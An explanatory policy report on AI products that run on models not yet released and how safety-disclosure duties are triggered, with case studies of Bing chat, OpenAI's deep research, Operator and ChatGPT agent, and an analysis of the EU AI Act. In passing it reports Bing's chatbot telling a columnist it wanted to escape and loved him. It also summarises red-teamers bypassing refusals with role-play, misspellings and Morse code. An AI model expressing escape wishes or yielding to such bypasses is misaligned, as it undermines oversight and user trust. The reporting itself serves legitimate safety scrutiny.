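# AI products built on unreleased models, and safety rules triggered by a model's release

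## What a model release is, and how a product can come before it

An AI company releases a model when it lets any customer use that model by name. Companies also sell products, such as research agents and code scanners, that run on models they have not released. Many safety promises and some disclosure laws require a company to test a model or publish something about it at release, and it is often unclear whether launching such a product counts as a release.

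Part of the trouble is that people use "model" to mean a brand name, a particular file of weights, or the system that answers them on screen.

### One training effort, many versions

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts through training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it on narrower material to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or use a web browser. Developers save the weights at points during training. Each saved state, also called a checkpoint or snapshot, is a *version* of the model, and so is each variant that someone fine-tunes from it.

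Several versions of a model can exist at once, and a single report can rest on tests of more than one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report from September, describes snapshots taken at various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would make the model score below its real ability. Anthropic used the final version for its automated tests on novel weapons.

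Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions" of its models that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Staff were using one of them, Model 2, heavily for coding and generating data, and it appeared to be more powerful than the company's top Mythos model.

This report uses *underlying model* to mean the trained model that a product runs on. Company announcements and news stories often call this the product's "base model", but in machine learning that term usually means a model before fine-tuning. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses it that way, and its count of base systems leaves out models that developers had further trained on human feedback. The model inside an agent has nearly always had a good deal of fine-tuning, so it is rarely a base model in that sense.

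### From a version to a product

Most customers have no use for a file of weights. The European Commission explains, in its answers to questions on the EU's AI Act, that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. Users interact with a *product*, which is a model together with its interface, tools, instructions, filters and usage limits.

The tools determine what the model can do besides write. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a remote web browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. The instructions are standing text from the developer that the model receives before the user's request. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, and limits cap how much each user can request. A product can also contain a second model. OpenAI's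 deep research agent, built on an early version of its o3 model, used the smaller o3-mini to summarise its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

None of this has to change the weights. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, with Fable's blocking more requests in biology and cybersecurity. Companies also sometimes replace a product's model with a newer version without changing the product's name. Both are hard for users to notice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that an interface can hide the layers on top of a model, and that content filters can skew people's impression of how well the model itself performs.

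### How outsiders reach a model

Solaiman sorted the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Companies have since added many intermediate steps towards the closed end. These are the main routes now, roughly from narrowest to widest.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already doing its job, though only for people inside the company. Employees often use the model with fewer safeguards than customers do and with more permissions, such as letting it change the company's code.

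Outside evaluators get access to a model before launch to look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. Their findings are meant to inform the developer's launch decision. The version they test may differ from the one customers get. Anthropic gives its external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

Under *restricted access*, chosen organisations or vetted users can use the model for their own purposes. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" whom the US government had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

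A *preview* is an early offering that a company labels "experimental", "beta" or "research preview". It may be open to the public or only to some paying users, and the label doesn't reliably show which. On its *Claude Security* product page, Anthropic describes a plugin as "in beta" and offers it to every user of Claude Code, its programming tool.

Other products give customers no direct access to the model. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 among other models, scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests patches. The customer receives these results but cannot ask Mythos arbitrary questions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* defends this arrangement by arguing that risk is much lower when users can only receive specific outputs.

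A programming interface, or API, lets customers send their own text to the model from their own software, usually with their own instructions and tools. The developer still runs the model on its own machines, so it can watch for misuse, limit the rate of requests and cut off access. This kind of control is called "structured access", a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to work by Shevlane. Anthropic used this control in June 2026 when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after releasing them, to comply with a US government directive.

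Once a developer makes a model's weights downloadable, anyone with the hardware can run the model, fine-tune it and remove its filters, and copies stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

A *general release* makes a model available to any customer under its own name, whether in an app, through an API or as a download.

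The order is only rough because it mixes how many people can reach a model with how much each of them can do with it. Only vetted individuals and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, while every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it through the Claude Security scanner, without vetting for the cybersecurity programme. The scanner reaches more people but lets them do less with the model. It is an imperfect example of an unreleased model in a product, since the same weights are on general sale as Fable 5.1. Solaiman noted in 2023 that a system can be "fully closed" on her scale and still reach the public inside a commercial application.

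### Testing a model and publishing the results

Most disputes about these products centre on the *system card*, which some developers call a model card. It is the developer's published report on a model's or product's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, who proposed a record of a page or two to accompany every released machine-learning model. Cards for leading models now run to dozens of pages or more, but, as The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) stresses, the company still writes its own card and chooses what to include.

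A card covers one release, whereas a company's safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess all its models together and come out on a separate schedule. The August 2026 report covered the company's models as of 15 July.

A company can test a model on time but publish its card late. Suppose it tests a model in January, launches a product built on it in February and publishes the card in March. If the tests were good and the company acted on them, the February users were as safe as they would have been if the card had already been published, but nobody outside the company could check. A late card is therefore weak evidence that a company skipped its tests, and a card published on time does not show which version of the model the company tested.

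### The five parts of a rule

It helps to take any promise or law in this area apart into five pieces.

The *trigger* is the event that makes a duty fall due. In the EU's AI Act, it is "placing on the market". For some duties in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, it is when a developer "deploys" a model. The ordinary meanings of these terms don't settle what they cover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report on internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

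The *object* is what the company must assess, which may be one version of a model, a model with all its versions, or a finished product. The *content* is what the company has to do or hand over, such as a set of tests, the full results or a short summary. The *recipient* may be the public, a regulator or the company's own board. The *deadline* is how long the company has after the trigger. Laws that look alike can differ in only one of these parts. For example, in Kwon and Casper's comparison, developers have 15 days to report a serious incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's.

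Kwon and Casper also explain why the rules so often take effect when a product is sold. Lawmakers borrowed the pattern from ordinary product regulation, where a firm finishes developing a product before selling it, and the danger comes from customers using it. But an AI company may still be training a model when a version of it is already in use.

An invented case shows how much the deadline for publishing safety results can depend on which event triggers it. On 10 January a company's staff start using version A of a new model for their own coding. On 10 February the company begins selling subscribers an agent that runs on version A. It continues training the model and on 10 April releases version B, under the model's name, in its app and through its API. The company has promised to publish its safety test results for every new model no later than the day of the trigger. The examples below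 change only the trigger.

| Trigger | Report due | Version it must cover | What the agent's subscribers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 10 January | A, as staff use it | A report one month old at launch, on a set-up without the agent's tools and filters |
| Launch of a product | 10 February | A, inside the agent | A report on what they are using, on the day they start |
| Release under the model's name | 10 April | B | No report for two months, then one on a different version |

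If version B disappoints and the company drops it, a rule triggered by the named release never takes effect, even though the company may sell the agent for years. The company may have tested version A thoroughly in January under any of the three triggers, but under the April trigger it doesn't have to show anyone the results.

Most of the argument about such products concerns the trigger, but the object can matter just as much. If the product launch is the trigger, what the company owes in April depends on the object. If each version counts separately, the company owes a second full report on B. If all versions count as one model, it may owe only an update, or nothing. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the February report had to cover only the agent, it might describe how well a web-browsing assistant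 resists malicious pages, which is of little help to a programmer who connects version B to her own tools.

Who receives the report matters most with the internal trigger. A public report on 10 January would reveal a model that competitors did not know existed, and companies would strongly oppose such a rule. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid that problem but leave the February subscribers as uninformed as before. Changing the deadline has a smaller effect. If the report were due thirty days after the product launch, it would come out on 12 March, still a month before the named release.

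There are four main views on whether a gap exists and what to do about it. The first is that existing law already covers the February agent, because the European and Californian definitions depend on supplying a model for others to use, regardless of what the company calls the event. The second is that the gap lies in developers' own promises, which they often tie to releases and then interpret for themselves. The third is that restricted access is itself a safeguard, since people who receive only a patch or a report can do less harm than people who have the model itself. The fourth and most demanding is that duties should begin once a company uses a powerful model internally, without waiting for any kind of release.

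## Products that ran on models not yet released, 2023 to 2025

All sides of this argument cite the same few launches, most of them by OpenAI. In each case, people could use an assistant before anyone could access the underlying model by name. The dates show how long people used the assistant before they could read what its developer knew about the dangers.

### Bing chat, five weeks before GPT-4

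On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that could look things up and discuss them. The model came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Microsoft said it was newer and more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used at the time, but didn't name it.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. That afternoon Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that anyone who had tried the new Bing preview in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". According to GeekWire, most people had assumed this, but Microsoft had never confirmed it. Microsoft had also customised the model for search, according to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing* (2023), so Bing's users had been using a different version from the one OpenAI released.

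OpenAI published GPT-4's system card with the model, 35 days after Microsoft opened the preview of its chatbot. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023) describes how OpenAI had earlier given specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks access to early versions for testing. The card contained a good deal of information about GPT-4 and weapons, but not much about how Microsoft's chatbot would behave.

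Bing chat's behaviour had alarmed people in February. It told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. A report on Bing chat itself might have prepared people for this behaviour. Publishing the GPT-4 system card earlier probably would not have, because the trouble arose in long conversations with Microsoft's own version of the model.

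Microsoft first previewed its Bing chatbot to a fairly small group. Two days after GPT-4's release, Fortune reported that Microsoft was opening the chatbot to everyone. The limited group therefore had access before GPT-4's system card came out, and the wider public got access afterward. This order may have been a coincidence with Bing, but OpenAI later followed it on purpose.

### The test in India

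Microsoft had already tested the Sydney chatbot publicly in India in November 2022, and users there had complained about its conduct, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may well have been true of the 2020 tests, but the statement did not identify the model Indian users were talking to in November 2022.

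Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a later *New Yorker* investigation, which found that Microsoft ran GPT-4 in Bing in India before the model's release, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw had told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company confirmed that they did after the *New Yorker* published its investigation.

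The shared body was the Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* says that the company and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and that models crossing them needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". A partner's search engine is a clear case of downstream deployment, so on that wording the Indian test needed a review even though GPT-4 was still unreleased.

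India differs from the other cases because, if the *New Yorker* is right, the companies had a rule that covered products as well as releases, and Microsoft went ahead regardless. However, Microsoft wrote its description in 2023, after the test, and the companies may have used looser wording in 2022. Microsoft also wrote that the board had reviewed GPT-4, which doesn't contradict the magazine, since the board could have reviewed the model for a later launch but not for the Indian one.

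OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI's lead counsel has disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

The best-supported claim is that GPT-4 ran in India before its release, because Microsoft conceded this after first denying it. The claim that it ran without clearance rests on the *New Yorker*'s reporting. The start date is also uncertain. If the November test already used GPT-4, people in India had the model about four months before its system card came out.

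### Deep research, launched without a card

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched a product of its own on an unreleased model. It added deep research to ChatGPT, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. This time the launch page, *Introducing deep research* (2025), named the model, describing it as a version of the "upcoming" o3 adapted for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, but customers could not yet use it. Only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got deep research, with a limit of 100 queries a month.

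OpenAI gave the agent's scores on two public benchmarks that day, along with several worked examples. Its safety information consisted mostly of plans to monitor the release and conduct "even more rigorous testing". If the safety checks kept meeting its standards, it expected to extend the agent to its $20 Plus plan in about a month. OpenAI released the agent without a system card, although it had published one two days earlier with a smaller model, o3-mini.

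*We're in Deep Research* (2025), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes public posts by Miles Brundage, who was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI until October 2024. Brundage was excited to try the new agent but "sad there wasn't a system card", or even a brief account of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He was worried because o3-mini was already getting close to dangerous on some capabilities, and the agent had doubled o3-mini's score on a very hard exam.

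He also asked what OpenAI's promise of further testing meant, and found the wording "very vague". It could have meant that OpenAI had run automated tests but had not started red teaming, or that it would withdraw the product if later tests showed a high risk. He agreed that releasing a system gradually and learning from its use has value, but he did not think a $200 price made anything permissible.

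On 3 February OpenAI added a paragraph to the launch page, saying it had carried out "rigorous safety testing, preparedness evaluations, and governance reviews" on the early version of o3 and had rated the model Medium risk. OpenAI said it had also separately tested the risks that web browsing adds and had added new protections. It said it would publish a system card when Plus subscribers got access.

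OpenAI's safety framework at the time, the Preparedness Framework, had four levels from Low to Critical, and the company could deploy only models that scored Medium or below after it had added safeguards. Readers could therefore tell from the paragraph that the model had passed, but not by how much, and they had little other information for the next 22 days.

Mowshowitz asked OpenAI about the card and received the same statement. He also reported that OpenAI tested a model under its framework before even a limited release, but considered itself bound to share safety information only once a new model reached Plus users, free users or API customers. This is his paraphrase of a private exchange, not a published policy, though it fits what OpenAI did.

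He thought OpenAI had drawn the line in the wrong place. Anyone willing to pay $200 could use the agent, and could open several accounts to get more queries, so the release was not very limited with respect to the gravest risks. He thought it made more sense to treat a chat product differently from an API. His point about price seems right to me for determined attackers, because $200 deters casual users far more than it deters someone planning serious harm.

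 Even so, the cap on queries did limit how much any one account could do.

On 5 February OpenAI extended deep research to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, 20 days before it published its system card.

### What the card added

OpenAI published the card on 25 February, 23 days after launch, and gave Plus subscribers access the same day, keeping the promise it made on 3 February. Plus subscribers got 10 queries a month, and the new Pro allowance was 120 (Willison, 2025).

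OpenAI repeated in the card that it had tested the model before giving it to Pro subscribers, and mentioned a final round of evaluations before launch. It also described red teaming by outside groups, one of the things Brundage had asked about. These testers got past some refusals with role-play, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. One of them used the agent to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

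Two of the findings would have mattered to an outsider in early February: this was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity, and several biology tests indicated that the company's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That ability would have meant a rating of High, at which the framework ruled out deployment. The one-word rating of 3 February was accurate, but it did not show how close the models were to a High rating.

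OpenAI wrote in the card that it had used the time before widening access for more human probing and automated testing of selected risks. It did not date the individual results, so readers cannot tell which tests informed the 2 February launch and which came afterwards. OpenAI has consistently said that it did the main safety work before the launch, but all of those statements are its own. Brundage asked whether the red teaming had happened, but did not claim that it hadn't.

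OpenAI did not offer the deep research model through its API until June 2025, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. The model's system card offers little explanation for the delay. In the section on persuasion, OpenAI argued that the model was too slow and costly, and its usage limits too low, for mass persuasion campaigns, and said it was rethinking how it assessed such risks. API access could weaken that argument, since customers can automate their requests and may get higher limits. But the current version of the section does not mention the API, so the argument cannot be treated as OpenAI's stated reason for the delay.

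OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 73 days after it released deep research and 50 days after it published that agent's system card. The report on the new release, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, was the first under a revised Preparedness Framework, which no longer tracked persuasion. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results, found that o3 did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The public therefore had two reports on o3, which covered different versions of the model and applied different versions of the framework.

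OpenAI gave free users access to deep research on 24 April, with five queries a month, and introduced a lighter version based on o4-mini. It had already published both system cards.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

The missing card is harder to explain because ten days earlier, on 23 January 2025, OpenAI had published a system card for Operator on the day it launched the product. Operator is an agent that uses a web browser on the customer's behalf, for jobs such as helping to plan a holiday. GDN Online called it the company's first agent of the year.

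Operator was also a preview for Pro subscribers only. OpenAI had developed its underlying model from GPT-4o and trained it to use a screen, but did not sell the model separately. By the standard OpenAI described to Mowshowitz, then, Operator did not require a system card. OpenAI may have published more than it thought it had to. But Pro subscribers who had seen system cards released with Operator and then o3-mini had good reason to expect one with deep research.

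Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI had rushed out deep research to draw attention away from R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. He stressed that nobody had confirmed this. A more mundane possibility is that the results for a version of o3, then OpenAI's strongest model, took longer to write up.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, again publishing a system card the same day. It combined deep research's ability to write reports with Operator's ability to act on websites. Its model was new, though from the same family as o3. OpenAI offered the model only inside the agent, so a rule triggered by the release of a named model would never have required a report on it.

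But a report mattered most for this launch, because OpenAI decided to treat the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which it defined as being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it chose to be cautious and turned on the safeguards that go with the rating. Less than five months earlier, it had described its models as on the cusp of this capability.

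The July launch required a card even under the position OpenAI took in February, so the card does not prove that the company had changed its policy. OpenAI noted that the agent would reach more people than Operator's preview had, and it offered the agent to Plus as well as Pro subscribers from the first days. Another Pro-only launch on an unreleased model would be a better test of whether the policy had changed.

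### The dates side by side

| Product | Launch | System card | Days from launch to card | Release of the model by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat (Microsoft) | 7 February 2023 | 14 March 2023, for GPT-4 | 35 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 (35 days after launch) |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | 0 | Not sold separately at launch |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | o3, 16 April 2025 (73 days after launch) |
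| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 | Offered only as an agent |

The timing varied between launches by the same company, even between two Pro-only agents released ten days apart. With deep research, the documented lapse was late publication. OpenAI says it tested the model before launch, but it published the results 23 days after the first customers got access.

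## The view that European law already treats such a product as a release

None of these launches broke the EU's AI Act, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2025, 16 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. On this view, the model inside an agent is on the market once people in the Union can buy the agent, whatever the company calls the launch. A company that repeated the deep research launch in Berlin today would therefore owe a safety report on the model.

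This view seems right for an agent on open sale in the Union. It is less clear how easily a company could avoid the rule, or whether anyone outside the regulator would get to read the report.

### What counts as supplying a model

The main definitions are in Article 3 of the Act, and the European Commission explains how it reads them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A company *makes a model available* when it supplies the model "for distribution or use on the Union market" in the course of business, even for free. *Placing a model on the market* means making it available there for the first time.

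These definitions refer to use, but not to a release, a brand name or a download. The reference to use matters because people who pay for a hosted model never receive the model.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its articles. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, reproduced in full on ai-act-law.eu, covers a provider that builds its own model into its own system and sells the system or puts it into service. In that case "that model should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. This answers a possible objection from companies that their customers are buying an AI system, which the Act regulates separately, and that the model is only a component.

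The European Commission gives nine examples of how a model can reach the market. Several are what most people would call a release, such as an API or a public download. Two others are products, namely a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. The last example is a model that a company uses only in its own internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. That would cover the model behind a code scanner that runs on the developer's machines and sends customers only patches.

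The audience does not have to be large either. In the Commission's reading, a developer places a model on the market as soon as it supplies the model to one other company in the Union that will build on it. A $200 subscription or a "research preview" label would therefore make no difference, nor would the distinction OpenAI made in February 2025 between Pro subscribers and everyone else.

### The February agent in Europe

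The invented company from earlier starts selling an agent built on version A of its model on 10 February and releases version B by name on 10 April. In this example, the company is American and sells the agent in the European Union from the first day.

The company is the *provider* of the model if it developed the model and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". This refers to the company's name, so it doesn't matter that version A has no public name.

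Bing chat would have been more complicated, since OpenAI made the model and Microsoft sold the product. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies its model to another company in the Union is the provider of the model, while the other company may be the provider of the finished system. If the two companies make their deal outside the Union, the model reaches the Union market when the product does. The developer is still the model's provider unless it has ruled out use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the seller becomes the provider. Microsoft's customisation for search would probably not have made it the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's rough test, that happens if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

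The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the amount of computation before the main pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the computers in advance anyway. The notification is therefore likely to be due many months before the agent goes on sale, but it only has to include the amount of computation and how the company estimated it.

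A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, for example because it is less capable than the leading models, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. A company therefore could not escape these duties by offering the model only through a filtered agent with usage limits, though it could count the filters and limits towards its duty to reduce the risk.

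According to the European Commission, Article 53 then requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's list does not include publishing the results of safety tests.

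### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the dates come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter turns Article 55 into specific steps. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups for the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

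The table assumes that the invented company signs the Code, works out on 1 June of the previous year that its model will pass the threshold, and takes all the time it is allowed.

| Step | Latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that the model will pass the threshold | 15 June | Commission |
| Safety framework, if the company has none yet | 13 July, four weeks after the notification | AI Office, within five business days of approval |
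| Full risk assessment of the model | Before 10 February | Reported in the Model Report |
| Model Report | 10 February, or about 3 March with an extension | AI Office |
| Update for version B, if it materially changes the case for safety | Before 10 April | AI Office, within five business days of approval |
| Public summary | No date given | The public, if necessary to assess or reduce the risks |

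The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can let a company deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk picture.

The full report requires much more than a typical system card. It must contain all the test results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, state its safety margins and describe the conditions under which its justification would fail. It must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

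Several of these requirements suit a product built on an unfinished model. The company must describe every version it uses or plans to put on the market, how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ. The AI Office would probably learn about version B in February, two months before its release.

The chapter covers models rather than finished systems, but its signatories agree to consider the software around the model where they can reasonably foresee it. The agent's browser and code terminal therefore belong in the assessment. If new tools or further training later materially weaken the company's case for safety, the company must redo the assessment and update the report before customers get the change.

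Updates matter because the Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so version B does not count as a new model on the market in April. The model behind OpenAI's Operator came from GPT-4o, so it would probably have counted under the Act as a change to a model already on the market, and OpenAI might have owed an update but no new report. A company could build several products this way, each more capable than the last, while placing a model on the market only once. Signatories must update their reports when capabilities change materially, but they are the first to judge what is material.

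### Models similar to one already assessed

The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets certain criteria. The company must still give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison, but it need not publish a summary or provide the six-monthly updates that signatories otherwise must provide for their most capable models on the market. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company also does not need independent external evaluators, and the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores.

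For these comparisons the Code treats each version as a separate model, so a company could not declare a stronger version safe just because it shares a pre-training run with an older one. The relief should be of little use to a company that puts its strongest new model into an agent before releasing it. It would help a company that builds a cheaper agent on a smaller model, where a missing public report would do the least harm.

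### How much weight a recital carries

Recital 97 provides the clearest wording for this view, but a recital is not a legal rule. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary for Apollo Research, cites a 1989 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule. It also cites later cases for the principle that a recital cannot depart from the law's articles.

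This is not a serious problem when the agent is on sale. No article treats a model as off the market because customers reach it through a product, and the definition already includes supply for use. The recital resolves an ambiguity in the article without contradicting it. Without the recital, the company could reasonably argue that it supplies a system and not a model, though it would still have to explain why access through an API counts as supplying a model and access through a chat window doesn't.

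The guidelines don't bind companies either. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment. But the Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on these guidelines. A company that followed a different reading would be relying on a court to agree with it several years later.

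### Previews as research

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. A company might argue that a paid preview is research, since companies learn a lot from previews.

The exemption for activity before a model reaches the market probably does not apply, because selling the preview puts the model on the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, but a company that charges $200 a month has a commercial purpose too. Pistillo cites an argument by Philipp Hacker and colleagues that a public release is unlikely to have research as its sole purpose.

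Pilots with a few chosen partners are harder to classify. An outside laboratory that probes a model for dangerous abilities is clearly testing it, but a bank that uses the model for a month on its own software is also doing ordinary work, even if both sides call it a trial. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, notes that the exemption for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the boundary between laboratory work and real-world testing is often blurred. A company that wanted to delay its Model Report could more easily argue that the bank was testing the model than that subscribers were.

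### Launching somewhere else first

The simplest way to avoid the duty is not to offer the product in the Union. A model that customers can use only in the United States is not on the Union market, however many customers it has. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, but it refers to systems, not general-purpose models.

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 and brought it to the European Economic Area three days later, though nothing suggests that it had the AI Act in mind. Under today's rules, the trigger would have been the European launch on 5 February. With the full extension, the Model Report would have been due on 26 February, the day after OpenAI published its system card. European law would therefore not necessarily have produced a full report any sooner, although the AI Office would have had the interim one.

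A company that expects trouble with its report could delay the European launch for months instead of three days. Europeans would then avoid the risks of using the agent themselves, but they would still be exposed to anything that someone elsewhere did with it. Most companies won't want to stay out of a market as large as the Union for long, but they lose little by limiting a short preview to American subscribers.

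### A report the public may never see

In the deep research dispute, Brundage and Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to publish its findings, but the Act might not have required it to do so by launch day. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details. The chapter sets no deadline for the summary.

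The report is still useful, because a regulator with the full test results can ask for more samples or demand changes, which readers of a system card cannot do. In February 2025 the AI Office would have learned how close OpenAI's models were to a High rating in biology, but outside researchers, customers and governments beyond the Union would have known no more than they did. The European rule should therefore reassure people who think the main problem is untested models, but it offers little to those who want outsiders to be able to check the tests.

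### Models that stay inside the company

The invented company's staff begin using version A on 10 January, a month before the agent goes on sale. Whether the Act already applies to that use is much more doubtful. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question but argues that the Act mostly does apply to such use.

The argument begins with the rules on AI systems. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including for the provider's own use. Article 2(1)(b) also covers anyone in the Union who uses a system under their own authority. A coding agent that a company builds for its own staff in Dublin could therefore count as a system put into service.

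The opposing view is based on Article 2, which treats general-purpose models differently from systems. It mentions placing models on the market but not putting them into service. The definition in Article 3 also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a company can put a system into service for its staff without placing the model inside it on the market.

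Pistillo has three answers to this. The first is to read "placing on the market" widely enough to include making a model available for the provider's own business, but he concedes that this would erase most of the difference between the two terms. He thinks the second, based on recital 97, is better. Staff usually use a model with tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system, and under the recital a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Third, he argues that under the opposing view the Act would, oddly, cover in-house tools built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the strongest general ones. He acknowledges that this result may fit a law whose duties for general-purpose models are lighter than its duties for systems.

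The recital gives less clear support here than it does for products on sale. Its next sentence provides that the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception takes priority over the sentence Pistillo relies on. But the following sentence provides that the most capable models, those with systemic risk, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital does not explain which sentence prevails. If the one on systemic risk does, the exception does not help the invented company, even if its staff only use version A to draft internal memos. If the exception can cover such a model, the dispute is about which uses are essential to a product or service. A company whose model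 writes most of the code for its products could hardly provide them in the same way without it, whereas drafting memos would probably be exempt.

Using a model to develop the next model is the most important and most disputed case. Apollo Research reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, by analogy with REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH limits scientific research to work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts work to scale up production as product development. Pistillo would accordingly exempt a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that speeds up the company's training process. The analogy is sensible, but the Commission doesn't have to adopt it. Apollo accepts that the Commission might extend the exemption to research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

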